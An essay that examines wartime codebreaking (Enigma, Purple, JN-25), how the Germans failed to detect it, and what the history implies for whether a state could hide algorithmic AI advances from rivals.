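# Secret codebreaking as a precedent for undetected AI advances

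## The argument from secret codebreaking

Several times in the past hundred years, a state has gained a great deal from codebreaking, or reading another side's scrambled messages, while that side went on trusting its ciphers. The best-known case is Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from high-level German and Italian ciphers in the Second World War. A number of highly placed people knew about Ultra, but it remained secret until F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, as Gregory Cochran recounts in the blog post *Enigma* (2012).

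Some people who think about artificial intelligence infer from such cases that a government or company might find a much better way to build AI systems and pull far ahead before its rivals noticed, just as codebreakers gained a large advantage by thinking and hid it for years. The comparison became more relevant in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Whether the inference holds depends on how ciphers fail and on what the codebreakers kept secret.

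### Ciphers and how they fail

A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and the key is the secret setting that sender and receiver share. Caesar's cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. Cryptanalysis means finding a way to read or forge messages without getting the key from its owners. Caesar's cipher is trivial to break because there are only 25 keys to try.

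A cipher can be insecure even if it has a large keyspace (the number of possible keys). Suppose the sender swaps each letter for another according to a jumbled alphabet. There are 26! such alphabets, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, too many to try one by one. But E is the most common letter in English, so its substitute will usually be the most common letter in a long message. The cryptanalyst counts letters, guesses a few, then guesses a whole word that probably appears somewhere (a crib), and uses these to work out the rest of the alphabet. The idea of exploiting patterns in the language alone reduces an impossible search to an afternoon's work.

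A break is a working method that lets an outsider read a cipher or weakens it substantially. A cipher's users can go a long time without suspecting a break. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) notes that the Vigenère cipher, which shifts successive letters by different amounts according to a repeating keyword, had a reputation for being unbreakable for three centuries. Modern cryptographers try to avoid such complacency through a practice that goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle. They publish their methods for others to attack and keep only the keys secret, but this open scrutiny doesn't help with attacks that nobody publishes.

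One cipher has no break at all if its users follow the rules. The one-time pad uses a random key as long as the message, and uses it once. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and add key to message letter by letter, starting again at A after Z:

$$c_i = m_i + k_i \pmod{26}$$

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QFZBWN. If the key is QMGBUD, the message is ATTACK, and if the key is ZBGTFJ, it is RETIRE. Every six-letter message has exactly one key that produces this ciphertext, and all keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns only the message's length, regardless of skill or computing power. But if the sender uses the same pad for a second message, the eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other. This cancels the key and leaves the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, which the eavesdropper can attack with cribs (guessed words or phrases).

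One-time pads are burdensome because the sender and receiver must share a secret key as long as all the text they will ever send, so most users choose something more convenient. An advantage from codebreaking therefore always depends partly on the state or organisation whose cipher was broken, which either chose a cipher with a weakness or used a good one badly.

Codebreaking is one part of signals intelligence, which means learning from intercepted communications, whether or not anyone can read them. An analyst who cannot decipher a message may still learn where the transmitter is, which stations communicate with each other and when traffic suddenly grows. A target who suspects a leak can therefore blame these other methods, which helps keep the codebreaking secret.

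### What can be secret, and what leaves a trace

"They kept it secret" can mean at least four things:

- that a programme exists
- what method it uses
- that the method works
- that somebody is acting on the results

A government may assume that its rival employs cryptanalysts, and may even know of a theoretical attack on its own cipher, yet wrongly believe that nobody could carry out the attack in practice. Similarly, a government can know that a rival is developing AI without knowing how well its methods work. The Chinese company DeepSeek was already publicly known when its R1 model startled markets and officials in January 2025. According to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the surprise was that the company had done so well at considerably less cost than American developers, partly through better algorithms.

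Secrecy is also different from tracelessness. An advance is secret if its owners have kept it from the target, and traceless if it leaves the target no evidence favoring it over ordinary explanations. An advance can leave traces everywhere and still stay secret because nobody puts them together. Passive decryption, reading intercepted messages without touching the target's systems, is nearly traceless, but acting on what the messages contain is far from traceless.

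An advance stays hidden as long as everything the target sees is about as likely without it as with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a navy loses a supply ship on one voyage in ten when nobody is reading its messages, and on two in ten when somebody is. Each sinking then doubles the odds that the cipher is broken. If the navy first put those odds at 1 to 100, it should put them at about 1 to 3 after five sinkings in a row, provided nothing else links the losses. The enemy can slow this rise in suspicion by attacking only where a patrol aircraft could plausibly have found the ship anyway, but it then has to let other ships through.

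### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument from codebreaking to AI runs as follows.

1. Some advances in codebreaking were mainly intellectual.
2. Those advances gave their owners a large advantage.
3. The targets did not detect them.
4. Algorithmic advances in AI, meaning improvements in how systems are trained or run that come from ideas and not from more hardware, resemble them in the relevant ways.
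5. So a rival could gain a large lead in AI without warning.

Records would support the claim that the advances were mainly intellectual if they showed that a few people made the decisive step with equipment their opponents also had, or that outsiders later reached the same result by reasoning alone. Evidence that the break needed a stolen codebook, a spy or an enormous plant would weaken the claim. Cases are harder to judge when a clever idea opened the cipher but an industrial organisation then had to apply it every day. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* argues that the British codebreaking machines were necessary, but that the organisation around them made them decisive, through traffic analysis, exploitation of operators' mistakes and disciplined routines for turning solved messages into something commanders could use.

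The best evidence for the size of the advantage is a decision that changed because of a decrypted message, together with a fair estimate of what the commander would have known without it. *Enigma* reports a modern consensus that breaking the German machine shortened the war by at least a year. Any such figure depends on an estimate of how long the war would have lasted without the decrypts, and it is smaller if other sources would have supplied the same facts or if the messages arrived too late to act on.

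Evidence of whether the targets noticed would be in their own files. If a target investigated a cipher, judged it secure, and then used it for sensitive traffic for years, that would be strong evidence that the target did not notice the codebreaking. Signs of suspicion, or a change of procedure that shut the codebreakers out, would be evidence against this. A target that suspected the truth and did nothing would be a middle case, because the secret survived but the advance left traces that a more alert rival might have caught.

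The argument depends mostly on how closely AI resembles codebreaking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists properties that are useful for this comparison. They include how complex an insight is, how many staff need access to it, where it is written down and whether outsiders can infer it from a system's behaviour. Some insights, such as a subtle training trick with no obvious signature, are "virtually invisible" from outside, while others, like the idea of a model that reasons at length before answering, are easy to notice and copy. The list also covers how well an insight transfers to other systems and how long it will stay valuable before somebody supersedes it or finds it independently.

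Their findings give the comparison with codebreaking mixed support. Transformative ideas in AI are often compact, like good ideas in cryptanalysis, but this also makes them easy to leak. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that something as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call. An insight is also of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that sudden, broad algorithmic leaps are rare, though nobody can rule them out, and that some improvements show their full effect only at large scale. If most improvements are like that, an AI developer may have to test an idea at large scale before knowing that it works. Evidence that small experiments had produced large gains, which rivals did not match for years, would support the comparison.

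Past rates of progress suggest how large a lead an idea could give. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a secret method needed only a tenth of the computing, rivals improving their own algorithms at that rate would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up. The same study puts the growth of training compute at roughly fivefold a year, which combines with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms to make fifteenfold. Rivals who could sustain both rates would close a tenfold gap in about ten months. These figures measure the initial gap and don't predict the final outcome, because the owner of the secret would also keep improving.

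The conclusion is also weaker than people sometimes assume. To support "could", the argument needs only a sound analogy and one codebreaking case in which the first three premises all hold. An intellectual break in one decade and an undetected one in another would not be enough. Showing that a hidden lead is *likely* would require knowing how often attempts at such secrets failed, and a collection of famous successes is a poor guide to that. A policymaker would also want to know which of the four secrets "warning" refers to, since learning that a rival has a large AI programme is some warning, but not the same as learning that the programme has just succeeded.

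### What strategists say about AI secrecy

Writers on AI and national security disagree about how much a state could hide. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think it unlikely that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could keep the project secret. Rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains, construction sites and the movements of its researchers, and satellites would easily spot the data centres. They point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. In a footnote, they note an exception that is central to the codebreaking comparison. Control would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale of training, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

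*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of strategic surprise, in which one state's sudden advance upsets the balance of power before others can respond. But its proposed remedy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), assumes that rivals can see much of what a state is doing. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect others to sabotage its project, which they can hardly do if they don't know about it. The paper argues that a remote, Manhattan-style compound would be easy to see by satellite and that spying on AI laboratories is easy.

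Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that observers would be watching the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible but are poor measures of progress, while a new algorithm, a new architecture or a more efficient way of learning from data might escape notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* makes the related objection that the scheme's red lines are unclear and nobody can monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites DeepSeek and the Soviet Sputnik launch of 1957 as signs that great powers can misjudge how close a competitor has come.

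In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concede that poor visibility would raise the odds of conflict, but deny that a rival could go entirely undetected. They argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that most projections give months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

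Part of this dispute comes from failing to distinguish between different secrets. Satellites provide good evidence that a programme exists, but much weaker evidence about its method or success, which are the secrets Arnold worries about. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which judges a hidden burst of AI-driven AI progress "somewhat unlikely, but plausible", argues that a data centre serving weak models to customers looks very similar to one running powerful models for internal research, and that most of the construction would be finished before the burst began. A rival would need spies, informants or stolen documents to tell which it was. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those to be available, but that is a claim about today's security, which laboratories could tighten.

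In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, expect other countries to hide any breakthrough made *with* AI that gives them a strategic advantage. They conclude that public silence should reassure nobody. Codebreaking is among their examples. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and perhaps a million dollars on one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers, the problem on which some widely used ciphers depend. By the paper's estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand such ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Because an answer is easy to check, a single success would be enough.

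Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that outsiders may find it "essentially impossible" to see advances made inside a small data centre. The two papers share an author, Jason Pruet, so their opinions are not quite independent. In their scenario, a state could use a model about as good as everyone else's and conceal only what the model had found, so it would not need a hidden lead in AI. Counting the state's data centres would not reveal those findings.

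In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) are less worried about new technologies appearing without warning. They argue that papers, patents and commercial activity now give ample early warning, and that the greater risk lies in unforeseen uses. They still list timing as a source of surprise, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. The early warning they describe depends on researchers continuing to publish. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes what intelligence agencies would have to rely on when research is no longer published, including financial records of chip rentals and hiring, interviews with researchers and people close to them, intercepted communications and protected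 channels for whistleblowers.

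## Enigma and Germany's security inquiries

Enigma was the cipher machine that carried most of Germany's secret military radio traffic in the Second World War. Arthur Scherbius's firm marketed it in the 1920s, and the German navy adopted a version in 1926, soon followed by the army. Polish mathematicians broke the army's machine in 1932, and the British, later with American help, read much of the traffic from 1940 until the German surrender. German cryptologists repeatedly investigated the machine's security in those years, and the armed forces kept using it until the end of the war. The records of these inquiries are the most direct evidence of how much Germany noticed.

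### The machine and its keyspace

The operator set the Enigma machine to the day's key and pressed a letter. Current flowed through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wired wheels that each replaced one letter with another. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by a different path to light a lamp showing the cipher letter. Each key press also turned the right-hand rotor one place, and that rotor sometimes moved its neighbour, so pressing A twice usually gave two different letters. A receiver with the same settings typed in the ciphertext and read the message off the lamps.

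The wartime army machine took three rotors from a set of five, in any order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rotor orders. Each rotor had 26 starting positions, so there were 26³ = 17,576 combinations of positions. Ten cables on the plugboard joined twenty letters in pairs and left six alone. The number of ways to do this is

$$\frac{26!}{6! \times 10! \times 2^{10}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{14}$$

and multiplying the three figures gives the keyspace:

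$$60 \times 17{,}576 \times 1.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{20}$$

Trying all of Enigma's keys at a billion a second would take about 5,000 years. But a cipher that jumbles the alphabet has about 2.5 million times as many keys, and it is easy to solve. Almost all of Enigma's keyspace came from the plugboard, and codebreakers found ways to avoid searching its settings.

### Breaking a message with a crib

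One message from 1941 was not broken until 2026, and its solution shows how the method works. On 10 July 1941 a German radio station sent an 82-letter message, now known as MVUEH, to the quartermaster of the SS Totenkopf division. Attempts to break it had failed since 2005. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) describes how Carter Leffer asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could solve any of the unbroken messages on Weierud's website. The model selected MVUEH and soon identified a possible link with another message from the same day, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. The sender of that message had repeated a place name, so the model tried ROSENOWROSENOW as its crib.

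Because the reflector always returns the current by a different wire, no letter can encrypt to itself. The codebreaker can use this to test where a crib fits. A crib of 14 letters could start at 69 places in a message of 82 letters, but any place where a crib letter lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext is impossible. The chance of avoiding every such match by luck is (25/26)¹⁴, or about 58%, so the codebreaker can rule out, on average, 29 of the 69 places before trying any keys.

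The next test removes the plugboard from the search. Let $S$ be the plugboard's swap, and let $P_i$ be the effect of the rotors and reflector on the $i$-th letter. A message letter $m_i$ becomes the cipher letter $c_i = S(P_i(S(m_i)))$. Since swapping twice changes nothing, this is the same as

$$S(c_i) = P_i(S(m_i))$$

Suppose, with invented ciphertext, that the R in the crib's first place encrypts to E, the E in the fourth place to S, and the S in the tenth place to R, so that the three letters form a loop. The codebreaker picks a rotor setting, which fixes every $P_i$, and guesses that the plugboard joins R to K. The equation then gives E's partner, which gives S's partner, which gives R's partner again. If R's partner is not K this time, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses for R fail, the rotor setting is wrong, however the plugboard is wired.

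The Bombe, a key-searching machine that the British first used in 1940, ran this kind of test at one rotor setting after another. A wrong guess has about a 1 in 26 chance of surviving each loop. With three loops in the crib, about 1,560 of the 1,054,560 rotor settings would survive by chance, and with four loops about 60. The surviving guesses reveal the plug connections, so nobody has to search the $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ plugboard settings.

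GPT-6 Astra wrote an Enigma simulator and a software Bombe, and the ROSENOW crib led to the key. MVUEH used a different rotor order from the day's other messages (253 instead of 512), so the message solved in 2017 had supplied the wording but not the settings. Weierud suspects that earlier attempts failed because the transcription of the ciphertext contained errors and because the left-hand rotor turned at the 72nd letter, a rare event that complicates a break.

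Wartime codebreakers got many of their cribs in a similar way. Ratcliff (2006) explains in *Delusions of Intelligence* that the German services coordinated so poorly that operators sometimes had to repeat whole messages word for word in several keys. Once codebreakers had broken one key, they could use the decrypted message as a crib for the next.

### What the Poles had found

Poland was the first to break Enigma. In 1932 it hired three mathematicians: Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski (Weierud and Zabell, 2019, *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*). They exploited the indicator, a short group at the start of a message that told the receiver how to set the rotors. The operator chose three letters and enciphered them twice, starting from a setting that all stations on the network shared that day. The first and fourth letters of the indicator therefore stood for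 the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

Rejewski's insight was to combine the two encipherments. The first is $S P_1 S$ and the fourth is $S P_4 S$. Undoing the first and then applying the fourth takes a cipher letter to its partner three places later, and because each encipherment is its own inverse, the combined effect is

$$(S P_4 S)(S P_1 S) = S (P_4 P_1) S$$

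The plugboard now only relabels the letters. Following each letter to its partner, then that letter to its partner, and so on, traces closed chains whose lengths depend only on the rotors. The Poles could work out these lengths from a day's messages and look them up in a catalogue. The catalogue covered 105,456 rotor settings (six orders of the three rotors then in use times 17,576 positions), according to AirVectors' *British Codebreakers In World War II*.

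This was advanced mathematics, but the Poles also had help from a German spy. Hans-Thilo Schmidt had sold Enigma keys, as *Cracking the Enigma* (2022) notes, and these helped Rejewski recover the wiring of the rotors. So the first premise of the argument from codebreaking, that the advance was mainly intellectual, holds for Enigma, though stolen keys contributed to the advance.

The Poles explained their methods to the British in July 1939. The Germans stopped doubling the indicator the following year, so the Polish methods stopped working, but the British Bombe used cribs and did not need the doubled letters.

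### The German inquiries

The first wartime inquiry led to the change of indicator. Meyer reconstructs the inquiry from captured files and post-war interrogations in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article that the US National Security Agency kept top secret until 2007. After Germany conquered Poland in 1939, German army cryptanalysts found decrypts of German messages among Polish papers, along with evidence that two mathematics students from Posen had drawn exceptionally large salaries. Two cryptanalysts, Fricke and Pietsch, questioned captured Poles, who maintained that they had broken Enigma but gave no details.

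The Germans then studied the machine again and correctly identified the doubled indicator as a weakness. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because that would have required a special deciphering machine or a long run on punched-card equipment. The Poles had in fact built such a machine. As a precaution, the Germans changed the indicator procedure and raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten. These changes also made it easier for them to dismiss the matter later, because any Polish success seemed to apply only to the old procedure.

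In 1941 the German navy lost the battleship Bismarck, partly because of Ultra. The Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007). The navy evaluated its ciphers that October and found "no problems", according to a bibliography at the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, which cites Timothy Mulligan's article on the subject.

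The air force came closer to acting on its doubts. When the Allies landed in North Africa in late 1942, an intelligence officer took his suspicions to General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), a US survey of captured German material, reports that Martini lowered his estimate of Enigma's security from 100% to 80%. Meyer remarks that it is hard to know what 80% meant. Martini also banned operational orders by radio, but the air force kept Enigma.

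In the spring of 1943, Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, doubted that Enigma was secure. German codebreakers had decrypted an Allied report that placed five U-boats in an area of the Atlantic where U-boats had been resupplying. Weapons and Warfare quotes his note that this was "disquieting", because no U-boat there had used its radio for several days. His concern was reasonable, since the Allies could not have taken bearings on boats that were not transmitting.

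Dönitz's signals staff had been reassuring him. Ludwig Stummel, then chief of staff to the navy's head of communications, spent several weeks on an inquiry, mostly talking to cryptanalysts and cipher specialists. *Ludwig Stummel*, a biographical article, summarises his reasons for finding no leak. He thought Enigma had so many variable parts that it would stay secure even if the enemy captured some of them, and the most important documents used water-soluble ink. He also thought the machine could be solved only by lining up many messages enciphered at the same settings, which frequent key changes prevented. These reasons covered theft and one kind of cryptanalysis, but not the crib attack that the British were using.

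The plainest warning reached the German navy on 10 August 1943 from the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, by way of Switzerland. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014) prints the text. According to the warning, the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The source was a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. Meyer writes that the Abwehr considered this person its best agent in Washington, though the secretary may only have talked to Swiss officials, who passed the story on. At about the same time, German naval staff noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous in early August.

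The naval cipher security department replied that continuous reading was out of the question. But it accepted that the enemy might have taken cipher material from a sunken U-boat, and ordered a change of settings under the keyword "Andromeda". Operators opened a sealed envelope containing a word and used its letters to shift the rotor and plugboard settings on their printed key list. The British calculated that someone who held the captured list and understood the method would have only 8 rotor orders and 26 plugboard versions to try, or 208 combinations. Codebreakers who were already finding keys with cribs could find the shifted key the same way.

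Meanwhile the army returned to the Polish case. General Erich Fellgiebel, head of its signal corps, ordered new interrogations in 1943. Two Polish officers in a Hamburg prison camp then volunteered that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before the war. They had been section heads and did not know the method, and Pietsch, who questioned them, did not bother to get details. The Germans concluded that the Poles had read some old traffic and that there was no current threat.

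In March 1944 the Allies sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker Brake at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean without arranging a cover story. The German navy responded by introducing special settings for each U-boat. It conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943. But it still maintained that this was possible only if someone had captured or betrayed all the cipher material, including the keyword.

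A German naval report of July 1944 said that the enemy could conceivably solve Enigma with extraordinary machinery, but that building such machinery to test this was not justified. That month the navy assigned Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, two other officers and ten men to work on solving Enigma. Frowein started with no knowledge of the machine, and within six months had found an attack that needed a crib of 25 letters (Meyer gives 50). The attack required 70,000 punched cards and about 220 hours of sorting against the three-rotor army machine, so ten ordinary sorting machines could test one crib in a day. Frowein pointed out that the enemy could have made the cards at the start of the war and used them ever since. The navy awarded him a medal and ordered changes to the rotors, but the changes came too late to matter.

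Frowein's result shows that little protected the Allied lead. A dozen people rediscovered the principle in half a year, using equipment that Germany already had. The message of August 1943 contradicts the Army Security Agency's 1946 claim that not even a hint of the Allied success had reached Germany. The record better fits Meyer's reading that by 1944 the Germans were behaving as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma. They blamed traitors and captured keys, and so chose remedies for those.

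### Ratcliff's explanations

Ratcliff argues that Enigma's defeat had less to do with a technical flaw than with "the systemic failure of an entire intelligence system". Part of the explanation is the Germans' trust in the keyspace, which gave Ratcliff's earlier paper its title, *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003). Good evidence for this comes from Fricke, of the armed forces high command. When the air force introduced a reflector that operators could rewire, he considered it unimportant because "the plugboard was the real safeguard", but cribs bypassed the plugboard.

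German specialists knew by 1943 at the latest that, despite its many keys, the army machine could in theory be solved with a suitable crib. After the war Otto Buggisch, an army cryptologist, listed five weaknesses for his interrogators: the fast rotor moved too regularly, the other two moved too seldom, the machine held too few rotors, the set to choose from was too small, and the reflector could not be rewired. The Army Security Agency thought that fixing any one of these could have made Enigma too hard to break. The Germans seem to have misjudged how much effort an enemy would put in. Wolfgang Franz, another of their mathematicians, recalled a general awareness that supposedly unbreakable systems would yield "if serious efforts were made".

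Meyer also compares two German cipher teleprinters, Sturgeon and Tunny. The Germans worried about Sturgeon after losing one in North Africa, although it was much harder to break than Tunny. They trusted Tunny completely, while the British read its traffic in great volume. No Tunny machine fell into Allied hands until after the German surrender. German confidence in a cipher apparently depended more on news of captures and leaks than on mathematical analysis.

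Divided agencies are, to my mind, a stronger explanation.

Weierud and Zabell count six major cryptologic organisations that seldom cooperated. In 1939 the army officer who held the captured Polish decrypts disliked his counterpart at the armed forces high command and never let him see them. A 1940 order from Hitler restricting secret information kept the Abwehr's warning of August 1943 from the high command's cryptologists. Meyer also believes the naval command did not know about the Polish case, although he records that its representatives attended some of the later interrogations. If one office had held the decrypts, the warning and Frowein's study, its staff would have found it much harder to explain each of them away.

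Fricke told interrogators that the cryptologists also never saw any German traffic, though they had always wanted to attack it as they would a foreign power's. They therefore could not know how many stock phrases and repeated messages operators were sending, and so how many cribs the enemy had. When they told army signals staff in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with those ciphers so far. These are the recollections of specialists with a motive to blame their superiors, but the army's own 1944 war diary records a similar quarrel between services and describes the navy's Enigma procedures as "totally inadequate".

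The Germans also blamed spies, radar and direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. *Search for Security*, a study of the surviving naval investigations, concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. Dönitz was still blaming radar at the Nuremberg trial. The mistake was understandable, because Allied radar and direction-finding were good and did help to sink U-boats, which made them a convenient explanation for all the losses. But they could not explain the report on silent U-boats in April 1943, and nobody seems to have followed that up with a test, such as sending a false rendezvous in Enigma and watching whether the Allies came.

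### How the Allies protected Ultra

The Allies worked hard to keep such explanations plausible. They limited who received Ultra and how. Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to field commands, guarded the material and delivered it to commanders. Naval decrypts went to the Royal Navy's Submarine Tracking Room and its American equivalent, according to HistoryNet. Reports often attributed the information to "Boniface", an imaginary agent in German headquarters.

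Commanders could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a direction-finding fix, could explain how they knew. The Allies often created that source by sending an aircraft to "discover" a supply ship or submarine they had already located from decrypts. They attacked after the crew had seen the aircraft.

These rules sometimes conflicted. Meyer notes that commanders did not trust intelligence that seemed to come from agents, so the Allies had to tell many of them the truth about Enigma, which meant more people could leak it. The cover rule also lapsed at the U-boat rendezvous in 1943, and German staff noticed the results. Meyer points out that the codebreaking went on for more than five years after the Germans learned of a Polish success, which refutes the Allied security doctrine that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success would destroy it. He thinks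 the codebreaking was precarious all that time, and that a few more interrogations might have ended it.

### What a cover story is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a reconnaissance flight could achieve. Suppose a naval staff thinks there is a 5% chance that the enemy has broken its cipher, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then loses a group of supply ships. It judges that such losses would have a 40% chance of happening if the enemy were reading its messages and a 5% chance otherwise, so they are eight times likelier under a break. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by eight:

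$$\frac{1}{19} \times 8 = \frac{8}{19}, \qquad \frac{8}{8 + 19} \approx 30\%$$

Now suppose that an enemy aircraft passed over each ship before the attack. The losses are then less surprising, with perhaps a 20% chance even if the cipher is sound. The ratio falls to two, the odds become 2 to 19, and the estimated probability that the cipher is broken rises to only about 10%.

Repeated losses, like the five sinkings in the earlier example, still add up as evidence that a cipher has been broken, but only if they are independent. Once a staff has decided that the enemy has a remarkable new radar, it expects further sinkings, so they add little to its suspicions about the cipher. German faith in Allied radar probably protected Ultra in this way.

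The starting estimate matters even more. A staff that initially puts the chance of a broken cipher at 0.1% is still below 1% after losses that are eight times more likely if the cipher is broken. An agent's warning that is ten times more likely if the cipher is broken then raises the estimate to only about 7%. With the same evidence, a staff that started at 5% would reach 81%. The naval department that called continuous reading out of the question in August 1943 was reasoning like the staff that started at 0.1%.

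Even a 7% or 10% chance of losing the U-boat war should have justified modest precautions. A rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made the rotors' movements unpredictable, was ready for production in February 1943. The Army Security Agency believed the new rotor would probably have stopped the daily solution of Enigma. The Germans put off deciding whether to use it because they still considered the machine secure.

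### Silence until 1974

The Allies kept their codebreaking secret after they won. Their interrogators questioned German cryptologists at length about Enigma's weaknesses without revealing that anyone had exploited them. When Fricke asked whether the Allies had solved a certain type of German hand cipher, they said they could not answer.

Experience after the First World War was one reason to keep the breaking of Enigma secret. In 1923, Winston Churchill revealed in his history of that war that Britain had read German naval messages, and according to *A Riddle Called*, this disclosure prompted Germany to adopt Enigma. A second disclosure could have warned every government that relied on rotor machines. Germany had supplied Enigma to Hungary, Romania, Finland and Italy, among others, and Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, could adapt its methods to related designs. Secrecy therefore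 protected future codebreaking as well as the reputation of past operations. Even with the secret kept, West Germany chose other machines when it rebuilt its cipher service.

The secret survived some early disclosures. A Polish book published in 1967 reported that young Polish cryptologists had solved Enigma, but former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's codebreaking service, insisted in his own history that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He argued in part that they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. He had discussed the matter with former enemy specialists, who had let him keep believing that the naval cipher was secure. In 1974 Winterbotham's book appeared, and the British government admitted that its wartime service had read thousands of Enigma messages.

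## Japan's ciphers and the warnings Tokyo received

Allied codebreakers also broke Japan's main diplomatic and naval ciphers, and Japan received clearer warnings of this than Germany did. Purple was the American name for the machine that encrypted Japan's most sensitive diplomatic telegrams, and Magic was the intelligence from reading Japanese diplomatic traffic. JN-25 was the American name for the Japanese navy's main operational code. Writers often confuse Purple with JN-25, as the Department of Defense's *West Wind Clear* points out, but the two systems worked differently and failed in different ways.

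### Reconstructing Purple

The Foreign Ministry introduced the Purple machine in February 1939. It used stepping switches, the devices that connected calls in telephone exchanges, instead of rotors. Each switch had 25 positions. A plugboard first divided the alphabet into a group of six letters and a group of twenty, and the machine replaced each letter with one from its own group. For the group of six, it had 25 substitutions, which it used in turn. Letters in the group of twenty passed through three stages of switches, which could be set in 25³ = 15,625 combinations.

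Splitting the alphabet into groups of six and twenty letters weakened the cipher. The switches even out the frequencies within each group but cannot change the group's total. If the six letters make up 30% of ordinary text, each of them makes up about 5% of the ciphertext, while each of the other twenty makes up about 3.5%. In a few thousand letters of traffic, the group of six stands out. Its substitutions also repeat every 25 letters, so a codebreaker can solve them much like a cipher with a short repeating keyword.

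This gave the US Army's codebreakers, led by Frank Rowlett, a partly deciphered message. Bigelow, a US Army command historian, describes it as a skeleton from which the team could occasionally guess whole words. Each guess was a crib for the twenty letters they could not yet read. Finding the pattern in those letters took much longer, and the team struggled for about a year. Rowlett worked fourteen-hour days, and the army's chief signal officer, General Joseph Mauborgne, visited almost daily.

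Genevieve Grotjan found the necessary patterns, and the engineer Leo Rosen realised that telephone switches could reproduce them. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1940* (2024), Rosen's replica began decrypting Japanese messages on 27 September 1940. Nobody on the team had seen a Purple machine. The Americans recovered part of one after the war. Each stage had three seven-layer switches where Rosen had used four six-layer ones, but this did not affect the cipher.

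Breaking Purple was a purer example of an intellectual advance than breaking Enigma, because Rowlett's team worked from intercepts, while Rejewski had keys from a spy. According to a Department of Defense article on Rowlett, the United States became "an unlisted subscriber" to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's network. The decrypts were also a major source on Hitler's intentions, which Japan's ambassador in Berlin, Hiroshi Oshima, reported to Tokyo.

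### Attacking JN-25 again and again

JN-25 was a codebook with a layer of encipherment on top. A clerk looked up each word or phrase and wrote down its code number, then added a number from a separate book of random digits, called the additive. The addition was digit by digit, without carrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code for "aircraft carrier" is 41527 and the next additive is 86394. The clerk transmits 27811. If another clerk uses the same additive on the code number 30916, the result is 16200. Writing $\ominus$ for subtraction without borrowing,

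$$27811 \ominus 16200 = 11611 = 41527 \ominus 30916$$

The additive has cancelled, as it does when a sender reuses a one-time pad. With enough such overlaps, codebreakers can recover the additives and strip them from other messages. This leaves code numbers, whose meanings they have to work out from context, a few at a time. A new additive book makes the recovered additives useless, and a new codebook makes the recovered meanings useless too. The codebreakers therefore had to rebuild their lead over the Japanese navy after each change.

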